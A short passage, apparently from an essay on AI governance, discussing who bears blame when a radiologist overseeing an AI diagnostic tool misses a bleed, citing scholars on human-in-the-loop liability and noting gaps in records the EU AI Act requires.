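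None of this settles who deserves blame. Chiodo and colleagues would hold the overseer wholly liable only if they had been malicious or seriously negligent, and even then they think designers have a duty to build in safeguards against such behaviour. Crootof and colleagues think policymakers should decide what a person in the loop is for before requiring one, and should say so if the person is there mainly so that somebody can be held accountable.

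A fair inquiry into the missed bleed would need the tool's version and threshold, what the radiologist saw on screen, how many scans were waiting, and any earlier warnings the hospital had received. The logs the AI Act will require may not record the workload. Without these records, the radiologist's signature may be the only clear evidence of who did what.
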